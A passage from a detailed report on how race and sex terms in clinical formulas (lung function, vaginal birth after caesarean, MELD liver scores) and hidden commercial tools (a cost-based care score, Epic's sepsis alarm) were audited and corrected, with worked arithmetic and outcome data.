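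Official bodies adopted the adjustment anyway, some of them to protect Black workers. A 1978 federal standard on cotton dust proposed a 15% adjustment so that employers would not turn away Black applicants because of their test results. Its drafters acknowledged other data in which the difference was 8%. The American Medical Association added a fixed adjustment to its guide for rating disability in 1984, and the American Thoracic Society followed in 1986.

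Objections continued but did not change the equations. In South Africa in the 1980s, the epidemiologist Jonny Myers and the lung specialist Neil White, who monitored the health of miners and factory workers, argued that social conditions explained the difference and called for one standard for everyone. In the 1990s, the asbestos manufacturer Owens Corning relied on the two associations' guidelines to try to keep Black workers out of a lawsuit in Baltimore, on the grounds that they did not meet race-specific criteria for impairment. In March 1999 the judge, Joseph Kaplan, overruled his earlier guidance and rejected the argument. That year, a national health survey produced new American equations, with separate versions for white, African American and Mexican American people. Hughes (2024), in *Ethnicity corrections in pulmonary function test reports*, recalls advising laboratories in a textbook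 13 years earlier to note a patient's ethnic origin on the report but not adjust the volumes, because the correction was "an arbitrary figure".

In 2012 an international network, the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), published equations based on data from 74,187 healthy non-smokers. These equations, known as GLI-2012, had separate versions for white people (57,395 people), African Americans (3,545), North East Asians and South East Asians, plus an average of the four for everyone else. The network later weighted the same data to make a single equation, GLI Global. The American Thoracic Society recommended it in 2023, 49 years after the Louisiana study, and the European Respiratory Society endorsed the recommendation. Laboratories can use GLI Global without asking anyone's race, although its makers used racial categories to set the weights.

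### Whether a lower average is a healthy one

The network fitted the African American equation to breathing-test results from healthy African Americans, so it describes their average fairly well. A reader who asks only whether the equation matches its data will find no fault. Critics ask whether that average is a good standard of health. Suppose children who grow up beside a smelter develop smaller lungs but never receive a diagnosis. An equation fitted to adults from that neighbourhood would make small lungs look normal, and a doctor who relied on it would have no reason to ask about the smelter.

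Researchers have not settled how much of the racial difference in lung function comes from social and economic factors. In a systematic review that Bhakta and colleagues cite, estimates of these factors' share of the FEV1 gap ranged from 2% to 43%. In a 1996 study of South African bank workers, a measure of social status explained as much of the variation in lung function as race did. In American survey data, poverty and education accounted for only about 10% of the gap. However, income and schooling are crude measures that miss much of what affects a growing lung, such as premature birth, infections and polluted air.

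Defenders of a biological explanation have pointed to body shape, since people of the same height can differ in leg length and chest size. In one study, sitting height explained up to 40% of the remaining variation in lung size, but in others it explained much less. Even a clear result would not settle whether the cause is biological, because childhood hardship also affects sitting height.

The society's experts could not agree when they met in 2021. Several later studies compared how well the equations matched patients' outcomes. With a single equation, Black and white people who had the same percentage of predicted FEV1 had more similar survival, symptoms and rates of emphysema than with separate equations. After that, 30 of the 33 participants backed the change. Of the other three, one believed that body proportions reflect the climates in which people's ancestors lived, one feared a loss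 of precision, and one agreed with dropping the separate equations but objected to the use of racial categories in building GLI Global.

The survival evidence is weaker than it looks because Black Americans die younger than white Americans, mostly for reasons other than lung disease. Any change that lowers Black patients' lung scores relative to white patients' will therefore make the scores fit survival better, even if lung function doesn't explain the difference in survival. Bhakta and colleagues make this point themselves. The results on symptoms and emphysema are more persuasive because they concern the lungs. In either case, the experts changed their minds because of outcome data that no one could have obtained by reading the equations.

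### The odds of a vaginal birth

A woman who has had a caesarean can schedule another one or go into labour and try for a vaginal birth. Each repeat operation is more dangerous than the last, while labour can end in an emergency operation and, in about 0.5% of cases, tears the womb. A research network funded by the US National Institutes of Health used records from 19 academic hospitals to build a calculator to help with this choice, published in *Development of a nomogram for prediction of vaginal birth after cesarean delivery* (2007). The calculator's inputs are age, body mass index, any earlier vaginal birth, a vaginal birth since the caesarean, whether the reason for the caesarean is likely to recur, and whether the woman is African American or Hispanic.

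The calculator is a logistic model. It adds up weighted inputs as simpler clinical formulas do, then turns the sum, z, into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

The weights are easiest to read as changes in *odds*, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Here the odds, p ÷ (1 − p), equal e^z, so adding a term b to z multiplies the odds by e^b. Rubashkin (2022), in *Why Equitable Access to Vaginal Birth Requires Abolition of Race-Based Medicine*, reports that Black and Hispanic women had half the odds of white women, which corresponds to a weight of about −0.69, since e^(−0.69) ≈ 0.5.

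A woman whose other answers give her an 80% chance has odds of 0.80 ÷ 0.20 = 4. If she is Black or Hispanic, the model halves those odds to 2, and her chance falls to 2 ÷ 3, or about 67%. The same halving turns 90% into 82% and 60% into 43%, so the term lowers the estimate by more percentage points for women in the middle of the range.

Many doctors came to treat a score of 60%, which was also in the middle of the range, as a minimum. Researchers from the same network had found that among women who scored below 60%, the mother or baby had serious complications in 3.1% of attempted labours and 1.5% of scheduled caesareans. A 60% chance is odds of 1.5. To reach it, a Black or Hispanic woman needed twice those odds from her other answers, which is a 75% chance. Every Black or Hispanic woman whose other answers put her between 60% and 75% scored below 60% only because of her race or ethnicity.

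Torri Mockler, a former gymnastics teacher in New Hampshire, has a Black and Native American mother and a white father. At an appointment in 2018, her doctor asked her race and, after hearing her answer, chose "African American" in the formula. The doctor urged her to schedule a caesarean. Consumer Reports' *Taking Race Out of an Equation for Childbirth* later reconstructed the calculation and got a 49.5% chance of a successful vaginal birth with that choice and 65.7% without it.

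Doctors could see the race term from the start. Later in 2007, a journal for family doctors published a worked example of the calculator's scoring chart, in which a 25-year-old white woman got seven points for not being African American and seven more for not being Hispanic.

### The predictors that the developers left out

Public criticism began in 2019, when Darshali Vyas, then a medical student, and her colleagues challenged the calculator in *Women's Health Issues*. They argued that its racial categories were imprecise. They also argued that it could widen gaps in maternal care, because Black women already had more caesareans than white women and a tool that predicted failure for them would lead to still more.

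The calculator's history gave critics a further argument. Consumer Reports describes an earlier study behind the calculator, which found that vaginal births after a caesarean succeeded more often among women who were white, married or privately insured. The developers left out marriage and insurance but kept race. Insurance predicts success only because insured women differ in money, health and care, and race could predict success for the same reason. The omission doesn't prove that, but it shows that the developers treated race differently from other social predictors. A reader could not have noticed this from the finished formula, which lists only the terms the developers kept.

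For *Automating Racism* (2024), Rubashkin, Asiodu and colleagues interviewed 17 clinicians and 31 patients at four sites in 2019 and 2020 and recorded some of their appointments. One clinician described a policy of offering a vaginal birth only to women who scored above 63% on the calculator. A specialist who had learned the calculator in training compared it to a script that doctors passed on without discussing the reasons for each step.

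Doctors often told patients the decision without explaining the formula behind it. When a Black patient with a score of 25% asked about a vaginal birth, her doctor at first told her only that they would schedule a caesarean. She had to press for the reasons, which included her race. Another woman, with a Hispanic mother and a white father, scored 40% as Hispanic and 56% as white, and her doctor encouraged her to choose white. Some patients questioned the race term as soon as they learned about it, while many doctors had used the calculator for years before doing so. The UCSF Bixby Center's *A patient-led approach to vaginal birth after c-section* quotes a Hispanic woman named Marta, who asked, "why would my race change what my body does".

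In 2021 the calculator's lead developer, William Grobman, and his colleagues published a version without race or ethnicity. They used data from the same registry on 11,687 women, 74% of whom had given birth vaginally, and added one new input, high blood pressure treated with medication. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen woman who had a vaginal birth than to a randomly chosen woman who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The new calculator's AUC was 0.75, the same as the old one's, so it could rank women equally well without using race or ethnicity.

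Researchers could have learned this earlier. By 2015 another team had built a model without race that reached an AUC of 0.72. *Understanding Clinician Knowledge About Race Adjustment* notes that versions for use outside the United States had left out race, which had proved insignificant. Vyas told Consumer Reports that the evidence had existed for several years.

Two models with the same AUC can give the same woman very different scores. In *Evaluating the Elimination of Race from VBAC Calculators*, Bervell, Hsiao and colleagues describe a review of 302 women who had attempted labour. Among the Black women who went on to give birth vaginally, 43.9% had an unfavourable score with race in the model and 12.1% without it. For Hispanic women the figures were 44.6% and 9.5%. This comparison has a weakness. It counts only women who succeeded, so a useless calculator that gave everyone a 99% chance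 would pass. Better evidence comes from comparing predicted with actual success rates. *Assessing the predictive accuracy of the new vaginal birth after cesarean delivery* did this at a large city hospital and found that the 2007 calculator had underestimated success rates for Black and Hispanic patients.

Some critics don't think the 2021 version is neutral. Rubashkin argues that body mass index and high blood pressure, which the calculator uses, partly reflect racism. Rubashkin also argues that the calculator assumes every earlier caesarean was necessary, although Black and Hispanic women undergo more unnecessary ones. By this argument, almost any term that predicts health could be a fault.

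### Whether a race term needs a cause

Critics of race terms worry that when a formula lowers a woman's predicted chance of a vaginal birth because of her race, her doctor may conclude that her body is the reason and not look for causes the hospital could change. *Hidden in Plain Sight* therefore asked developers to check whether a plausible causal mechanism justifies each race term. Grobman came to share part of this concern, and said it would be "a fundamental bad" if his calculator strengthened the idea that race is biological.

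The economist Charles Manski rejects the demand for a cause. Manski (2022), in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, argues that a doctor can only lose by ignoring a fact that helps to predict illness. Take the ovarian tumour example again, where a true alarm is worth 80, a false alarm costs 5 and doctors should act when the risk is above about 6%. Suppose, with invented figures, that two equally large groups of patients differ only in race, and that the risk is 4% in one and 10% in the other. A doctor who knows this operates only on the 10% group. A doctor who ignores race sees a risk of 7% in everyone and operates on everyone. The 10% group fares the same as before, but each patient in the 4% group is worse off on average by

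0.96 × 5 − 0.04 × 80 = 1.6

If the two risks are 1% and 8% instead, a doctor who ignores race estimates everyone's risk at 4.5% and operates on nobody. Each patient in the 8% group is then worse off by 0.08 × 80 − 0.92 × 5 = 1.8. Ignoring race can therefore harm either group, depending on the risks, and never benefits either one. This is why Manski concludes that removing race would harm patients of all races.

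He adds that it makes no difference why race predicts illness. Doctors ask whether a woman's mother or sister had breast cancer. The answer may be informative because relatives share genes or surroundings, and doctors use it without first finding out which. He challenges his opponents to explain why doctors may use every other predictor but not race.

Manski's mathematics is correct, but it depends on conditions that these two formulas did not meet. He assumes that the probabilities are accurate, that doctors choose whatever is best for each patient, and that one patient's care does not affect another's. The birth calculator's probabilities were too low for Black and Hispanic women in at least one hospital, and some clinics enforced a cutoff whatever the patient preferred. A low prediction could also be self-fulfilling, since a woman whose doctor steers her into a scheduled caesarean has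 no chance of a vaginal birth. Because the new model ranked women as well as the old one did, dropping race lost little of the information that his argument is about.

Manski's argument applies even less directly to lungs. A reference equation estimates how much air a healthy person would blow out, rather than the probability that a patient is ill. Donor lungs are also scarce, so giving one patient a transplant makes another wait. Manski accepts that a formula that estimates the wrong quantity can be biased whatever its inputs. His argument is strongest where race adds information that the formula's other inputs don't supply. For example, when hospitals deleted the race multiplier from the kidney formula without otherwise changing the formula, estimates for Black patients became less accurate.

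Two official efforts to settle the dispute produced no general rule. According to Horsfall and colleagues, the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a US government body, reviewed the literature and concluded in 2024 that the benefits and risks of removing race depend on the clinical context. It also asked researchers to rely less on simulations and observe what happens to patients. A panel of 14 experts then wrote guidance called GUIDE, which separates *bias*, meaning that a formula is less accurate for some groups, from *unfairness*, which can arise even with an accurate formula when it is used to ration something scarce. The panel advised against removing race from a formula before checking the effect on both.

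### Who gains and who loses from one lung equation

Researchers used data on 369,077 people to estimate the effects of replacing GLI-2012 with GLI Global across the United States. The change could alter the classification of breathing impairment for 12.5 million people, eligibility for certain jobs for 2.28 million and military disability compensation for 413,000. Diagnoses of breathing impairment without blocked airways could rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among white people. Annual disability payments could rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by $0.5 billion for white veterans. Yet the two sets of equations predicted symptoms, new disease and death almost equally well, with differences of about 0.01 or less on a scale equivalent to the AUC, so predictive accuracy gave no reason to prefer either one.

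The change also doesn't consistently help or hurt Black patients. Bhakta and colleagues worked out examples for patients close to a cutoff, and the table shows these patients' percentages of predicted lung function under the Black equation and under an average one.

| Decision | Cutoff | Black equation | Average equation | Result of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral for a lung transplant | Below 40% | 42% | 38% | The patient gets a referral |
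| Life insurance | Below 60% | 60% | 56% | The patient pays a higher premium |
| Lung cancer surgery | Below 30% (predicted after surgery) | 31% | 28% | The patient needs an exercise test first |
| Breathing support for muscle weakness | Below 50% | 57% | 53% | No change |

The equation used to interpret a lung test can change whether surgeons recommend an operation. Michigan Medicine's *Impacts of the removal of race-correction in lung pulmonary function tests* describes a study of Black patients with lung cancer, led by Sidra Bonner, a surgery resident at the University of Michigan. Of the 16 hospitals in one state's quality programme that had operated on such patients, 15 used race-corrected lung tests. The team then gave 225 surgeons a description of a patient, chosen at random from three versions that differed only in the equation behind the lung result. With the African American equation,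 the patient's predicted lung function after surgery was 49%, and 79% of surgeons recommended removing the diseased lobe. With the equation for other or multiracial patients, it was 45%, and 62% recommended removal. With the race-neutral equation, it was 42%, and 53% recommended removal.

The patient's lungs were the same in every version, so the surgeons were responding to a change in the comparison group. *Association of preoperative lung function with complications* (2024) reports that the choice of equation made no meaningful difference to how well lung function predicted complications after this operation, which suggests that many of the surgeons were wrong to change their advice. Removing the race term without revisiting the cutoffs changes only part of the decision rule. These were imaginary patients, and surgeons may adjust once they are used to the new numbers. But if they don't,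 a reform meant to help Black patients could deny some of them an operation for cancer.

### What the coefficient could settle

Anyone who read the birth calculator in 2007 could have worked out that its race term halved the odds, and that women whose predicted chance was between 60% and 75% without the term would fall below a cutoff of 60% with it. A reader of the lung equations could similarly find every patient whose result was normal under one equation and abnormal under another. An advantage of a legible rule is that readers can calculate whom a term affects and by how much.

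A weight of −0.69 does not show why Black and Hispanic women had fewer vaginal births, and a predicted FEV1 of 3.84 litres does not show whether the people behind that average had grown up in good health. Readers filled these gaps with what they already believed about race, so they could agree on the arithmetic and still reach opposite judgments. The birth calculator's developers largely resolved the practical question by running a new regression without race. That approach could not settle the dispute over lungs, because the equations with and without race predicted illness about equally well. Doctors had to decide what lung function to count as normal and which patients should bear the harm from mistakes.

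## Faults found from patient outcomes, in readable and in hidden tools

Anyone who read the kidney, lung and childbirth formulas could see their race terms. Other faults are not apparent from reading a formula. Researchers audited patient outcomes and found such faults in three tools that American hospitals use: a score that ranks patients for liver transplants, a commercial score that selects patients for extra care, and an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The liver score's formula is public, including every coefficient, but companies own the other two tools and keep their formulas private.

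For an outcome audit, researchers need the scores that a tool gave to real patients and those patients' outcomes. They can then check whether people with the same score fared equally well in every group, or whether people who fell ill had higher scores than people who didn't. For either check, they must choose which outcome counts, just as the developers did when they chose a target, and an auditor who chooses the wrong one can pass a faulty tool. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* reports that there is no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking deployed models for bias, so audits depend on somebody who has the data taking an interest.

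### A liver score with no term for sex

The United States has fewer donor livers than patients who need them, and it offers them to the sickest patients first. In 2002 the organisation that runs the national waiting list replaced a partly subjective ranking with the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), which predicts whether a patient will survive the next three months. Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation*, describe the aim as an objective measure built from common laboratory tests. The formula is:

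MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Bilirubin is a pigment that a healthy liver clears from the blood, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine is the muscle waste product that doctors also use to estimate kidney function. The symbol ln is the natural logarithm. Laboratory values below 1 count as 1, so no test can subtract points. The maximum score is 40, and patients with higher scores are offered a donor liver earlier.

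For example, a woman and a man might both have a bilirubin of 3 and an INR of 1.5, while her creatinine is 1.0 and his is 1.2. The two shared tests and the constant give each of them 15.1 points. Her creatinine adds nothing, because ln(1.0) is 0, and his adds 9.57 × ln(1.2) ≈ 1.7 points. After rounding, she has 15 points and he has 17, so he is ahead of her in the queue.

Because women have less muscle on average, they make less creatinine, so her lower level does not mean that her kidneys are healthier. The race-free kidney equation of 2021 gives an eGFR of about 67 for a 55-year-old woman with a creatinine of 1.0, and about 71 for a man of the same age with a creatinine of 1.2. She gets fewer points even though her kidneys are probably a little worse than his.

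The fault in the MELD formula was that it had no term for sex. Readers notice an omission only if they already know what should be there. The students who objected to the kidney equation could point to its race term, but a reader who searched MELD for a suspicious term would have found only three blood tests.

Some readers did have that knowledge, because laboratories in those years were adopting a kidney equation that multiplied a woman's result by 0.742. That equation implies that a woman has about 77% of the creatinine of a man with the same age and kidney function. This lowers her MELD score by 9.57 × ln(1 ÷ 0.77) ≈ 2.5 points, provided that both creatinine values are above 1. Di Napoli and colleagues cite research that puts the shortfall at up to 2.4 points. So anyone who compared the two published formulas in 2002 could have predicted the size of the fault fairly well. Kidney equations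 are less reliable in people with failing livers, but the direction of the error was clear.

### Fifteen years from the first reports to a new score

Researchers began reporting in 2008 that women were doing worse than men under MELD, which they could do because a national registry records every patient on the waiting list and their outcome. *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents* cites studies in which women had 30% higher odds of dying while they waited. It also reports that women's transplant rate was 9% below men's before MELD and 14% below afterwards. These rates suggest that MELD widened an existing gap, although *GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 severity scores to address sex disparities* states that the disparities in access did not exist before MELD.

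The correction came in July 2023. Researchers have written more about why the gap was hard to fix than about why nobody fixed it sooner. One difficulty was that creatinine caused only part of the gap. Di Napoli and colleagues also point to body size, since a small woman often can't take a liver from an average-sized donor. Patients with liver cancer can receive extra "exception" points, and men get this cancer more often. Revising the blood-test formula would not supply smaller livers or change who qualifies for an exception.

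Another difficulty was that MELD was meant to measure only the severity of disease, and *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* notes that some later adjustments seem to contradict that intention. Adding points for being female can look like a departure from it, but can equally serve it, because the old score understated how ill women were.

The network did revise MELD once in the meantime, adding blood sodium, another predictor of death, in 2016. Di Napoli and colleagues credit this version with a 27% fall in deaths on the waiting list, but *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* reports that it worsened the disparity between women and men. A revision can therefore improve a formula's predictions overall while worsening a fault that affects one group, and anyone auditing only total deaths would have judged this one a success.

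The 2023 version, MELD 3.0, is:

MELD 3.0 = 1.33 [if female] + 4.56 × ln(bilirubin) + 0.82 × (137 − Na) − 0.24 × (137 − Na) × ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 × ln(INR) + 11.14 × ln(creatinine) + 1.85 × (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 × (3.5 − albumin) × ln(creatinine) + 6

Na is sodium, and albumin is a protein that the liver makes. If both are normal, the four terms that contain them are zero. The woman in the example then scores 16.0 and the man 16.7, so the difference between them shrinks from 1.7 points to 0.7. Some difference remains partly because the weight on creatinine has risen. The developers estimated the 1.33 points from deaths on the waiting list, so the points need not match the creatinine shortfall exactly. They also lowered the level at which creatinine stops adding points from 4.0 to 3.0, which reduces its maximum contribution from 13.3 points to 12.2.

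Reformers removed a term for a demographic group from the kidney and childbirth formulas, but they added one, for sex, to MELD. Someone who objected to any formula that includes sex would have ranked the old MELD above the new one.

### Whether MELD 3.0 has helped

The developers' simulation predicted 7,788 deaths on the waiting list with MELD 3.0 and 7,850 with its predecessor, a difference of less than 1%. They expected a larger effect on the ranking, with about 15% of women moving to a higher score.

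Di Napoli and colleagues compared patients who joined the list before and after the change and concluded that MELD 3.0 had failed to close the survival gap between women and men. Their figures are less clear. The share of patients who survived for 180 days fell from 92.9% to 92.3% among women and from 93.9% to 92.8% among men. The gap narrowed from 0.95 percentage points to 0.51, but only because survival fell further among men.

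The paper's standard errors imply that the 0.44-point change in the gap has a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way, so the gap could have closed completely or grown. The paper also describes each group as covering 443 days, but the dates it gives span 324 and 417 days. The finding that women's risk of death was about 16% higher than men's combines both periods, so it can't show whether anything changed between them.

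The criticism that MELD 3.0 treats all women alike is more persuasive. Every woman receives 1.33 points regardless of height, although research cited by Di Napoli and colleagues found higher mortality among women shorter than 166 centimetres. Other work suggests one or two extra points for the shortest 8% of women would be enough to reduce their deaths. The developers considered height but chose sex because they judged its effect larger and more consistent.

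### A score that predicted cost

Many health systems run programmes that give their sickest patients dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial software to decide who needs one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products. By industry estimates, tools of this type are applied to about 200 million Americans a year.

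Researchers who study proprietary tools usually have to work from outside and guess at the causes of what they find. This team worked with a large academic hospital that used the tool and had the insurance claims fed into it, the scores it produced, and records of patients' later health and costs. The team also knew what the developers had built the tool to predict. It compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015.

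The hospital's software automatically selected every patient who scored above the 97th percentile. Black patients made up 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above this cutoff. An auditor who checked only whether Black patients received their share of places would have found no problem, and might even have thought the tool favoured them.

Obermeyer and colleagues asked instead whether Black and white patients with the same score were equally ill. In symbols, a score R is fair in this sense if

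E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

where Y is an outcome and E[Y | R, Black] is its average among Black patients with score R. The team let Y be the number of active chronic illnesses. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. When the team let Y be the cost of care, the two sides roughly matched. The tool was doing what its developers had built it to do, which was to predict cost.

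Cost is a poor measure of illness when one group gets less care. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses than white patients but cost only 12% more. They made fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year compared with 4.9) and nearly twice as many emergency visits. A patient who can't easily see a doctor costs less until something goes badly wrong, so a tool that predicts cost underestimates how ill that patient is.

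To estimate how much the fault mattered, the team ran a simulation that gave places to sicker Black patients below the cutoff instead of healthier white patients above it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure measures the size of the disparity, and a hospital should not expect to reach it by changing only what the model predicts. When the researchers trained their own models on the hospital's data, the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% with a model that predicted cost and 26.7% with one that predicted chronic illness.

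The company repeated the analysis on its own national data and found the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients. Working with the researchers, the company combined a prediction of health with the prediction of cost, and the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. They could make this change quickly because they already had the health data and only needed to change the prediction target.

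It is not publicly known whether hospitals received a corrected version. The 84% comes from an experiment on the company's data, not from a product in use. When doctors replaced the kidney equation, anyone could see the new coefficients and the date of the change, but outsiders can't tell whether a company has changed a private score. The study had some influence on how others check such tools. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* uses this case as its example of a biased target and tells reviewers to ask whether a target is an appropriate stand-in for patients' outcomes or needs.

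### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

Sepsis damages the organs and plays a part in about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. It is easier to treat early, but its first signs are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose electronic records software is used in more than half of American hospitals, released a model that calculates each patient's sepsis risk score every 15 or 20 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was logistic, like the childbirth calculator, so anyone with some training could have read it if Epic had published the coefficients.

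Karandeep Singh and his colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and published the results in June 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model's AUC was 0.63 (0.5 is no better than chance), while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays and still missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. Doctors would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. An early warning could have helped most when doctors had not given a sepsis patient antibiotics in time, and the model flagged 183 such patients, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

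In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributes the discrepancy to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Its developers had therefore built a model that predicted when clinicians would notice sepsis, which Singh points out they sometimes miss. He adds that Epic's analysis was not wrong, since the two sides had defined sepsis differently.

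One of the model's inputs, antibiotic orders, made this worse. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model could raise a patient's risk score after the doctor had acted, and this would still count as a correct prediction.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy came from such signs. They scored the model three times on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, each time discarding more of its later predictions.

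| Predictions counted | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The same scores for the same patients can look excellent, mediocre or useless depending on how late in the stay the auditor keeps counting them. Part of the fall also occurs because a model has less information early in a stay. To allow for this, the team built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but less steeply than the AUC of Epic's model.

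Epic disputed the 2021 results. According to Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, the company objected that the researchers had not calibrated the model to their own patients, had defined sepsis differently and had not acknowledged two earlier studies of the model. In September 2021 Epic publicised an independent study in which its warning system led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes for patients (Epic, 2021). Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. A model with a low AUC could still help in a hospital where staff respond well to alerts, so these results don't necessarily conflict with Singh's.

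### The replacement and its uncertain trigger

Epic replaced the model in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Epic began developing the new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, so the study's publication can't have started the work. Epic may have heard about the results early, customers may have complained, or the company may have planned a new version anyway. The criticism that followed publication may have affected how fast Epic worked or what it changed. Becker's gives the release date as August 2022, while *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) gives November 2022.

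Epic trained the new version on a different target, a research definition called Sepsis-3 that requires both a suspected infection and evidence of failing organs. Each hospital can retrain the model on its own patients. The new version is also harder to read. The old one was a single weighted sum, while the new one combines the results of many decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the trees before it. Publishing the new model would therefore help a reader much less than publishing the old one, which any statistician could have understood.

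The new version nevertheless predicts sepsis better than the old one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. For predictions made before doctors showed any suspicion of sepsis, the new version's AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. False alarms remain common. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the health system.

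The new target still has some of the old problem, because a case counts under Sepsis-3, as the researchers applied it, only if a doctor ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. Sepsis that nobody recognised or treated is therefore missing from the data, both when Epic trains the model and when researchers audit it. Results also still depend on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues tested the new version on 198,494 visits and found an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 under three standard definitions. Under Sepsis-3, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

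Many hospitals kept the old version. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that two county emergency departments used it through 2023. It caught 14.7% of sepsis cases there, with a median warning of zero minutes. According to Epic figures reported by Wong and colleagues, 95 organisations used the new version in August 2025 and more than 100 still used the old one.

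### What the three cases can show

MELD was not corrected for sex until 21 years after its introduction and 15 years after the first reports of a disparity. Epic replaced its sepsis model about four years after releasing it and about a year and a half after the Michigan study. The hidden tool was changed much sooner than the readable one, but this comparison is weak evidence that secrecy does no harm.

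The two corrections differed in ways unrelated to legibility. A liver that goes to one patient can't go to another, so any change to MELD moves some people down the list, and a national body has to defend the decision to all of them. Epic could change its sepsis model alone, and a more accurate alarm takes nothing away from anyone. The sepsis model also performed badly for patients in general, which gave every hospital that paid for it a reason to want a better one, whereas MELD worked well enough for most patients but poorly for a particular group.

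The comparison also leaves out private tools whose faults nobody has found yet. It leaves out the cost-based score because there is no public correction date for calculating a revision lag.

The cases are better evidence about what is possible, because one good example is enough to show that and the small number of cases matters less. MELD shows that a fault can remain in a formula with three inputs, printed in full and used by specialists every day, until someone counts deaths. The two commercial tools show that researchers can find a serious fault without reading any coefficients.

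Secrecy did limit who could do the audits. Any qualified researcher could apply for the national transplant data and compare women with men, but only a hospital that had bought Epic's model or the cost-based score had outputs to compare with its patients' records. Singh therefore called for more open-source models, which outsiders can test easily and hospitals can switch off if they prove useless. He wanted more people to be able to run the models and check their results, which is different from being able to read them.

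### Whether knowing the target counts as reading the rule

It is debatable whether the cost-based score was a hidden tool. Obermeyer and colleagues knew what it predicted, which is part of what a reader of a rule would want to know. They write that without a tool's training data, objective function and method, researchers "can only guess" at the mechanism behind a disparity. Singh likewise could explain the sepsis model's poor results only because he knew how Epic had defined a case. If partial disclosure made both explanations possible, these audits are evidence for legibility.

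The objection holds for explaining the faults but is weaker for finding them. The comparison that showed Black patients to be sicker at the same score required only scores and medical records, so a team that didn't know the target would have found the same 26.3% difference. It might also have worked out the cause by testing outcomes until it found one on which Black and white patients with the same score matched. Cost would have been an obvious candidate. But without knowing the target, the team would have had a weaker case to bring to the company, which could more easily have blamed something else.

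The key disclosure, that the tool predicted cost, fits in one sentence and reveals none of the weights. It is close to the disclosure of goals that Loi and colleagues recommend. If the company had instead published every weight without naming the target, a reader would have seen a long list of sensible-looking weights on last year's diagnoses and treatments, none of them on race, and would have had little reason to suspect that the score understated how ill Black patients were.

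## How long correction took across formulas, and what set it off

Medical organisations corrected six widely used American formulas between 2021 and 2024, 10 to 49 years after publication. They were the lung correction, the kidney function equation, the liver score MELD, the childbirth calculator, the Kidney Donor Risk Index (which rates kidneys from deceased donors) and the pooled cohort equations (which estimate a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years). The table gives their dates, then lists four tools that still had race terms in June 2020, some of which may have changed since.

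| Formula and disputed feature | Published | First published objection | Corrected | Years before / after the objection | Immediate trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung function: race correction | 1974 | 1980s | 2023 | About 10 / about 40 | Studies of patients' outcomes |
| Kidney function (eGFR): race multiplier | 1999 | 2008 | 2021 | 9 / 13 | Hospitals dropping the term, then the protests of 2020 |
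| MELD: no term for sex | 2002 | 2008 | 2023 | 6 / 15 | Unclear, though registry data had shown the gap since 2008 |
| Childbirth calculator: race and ethnicity | 2007 | 2019 | 2021 | 12 / 2 | A critique by a medical student and her colleagues |
| Kidney Donor Risk Index: race | 2009 | 2017 | 2024 | 8 / 7 | A request from a committee of the transplant network |
| Pooled cohort equations: separate equations by race | 2013 | 2018 | 2023 (successor), 2026 (cholesterol guideline) | 5 / 5, or 8 to the guideline | Newer data and the kidney precedent |
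| Osteoporosis questionnaire: points for not being Black | 1998 | By 2020 | Unchanged in June 2020 | Up to 22 / – | – |
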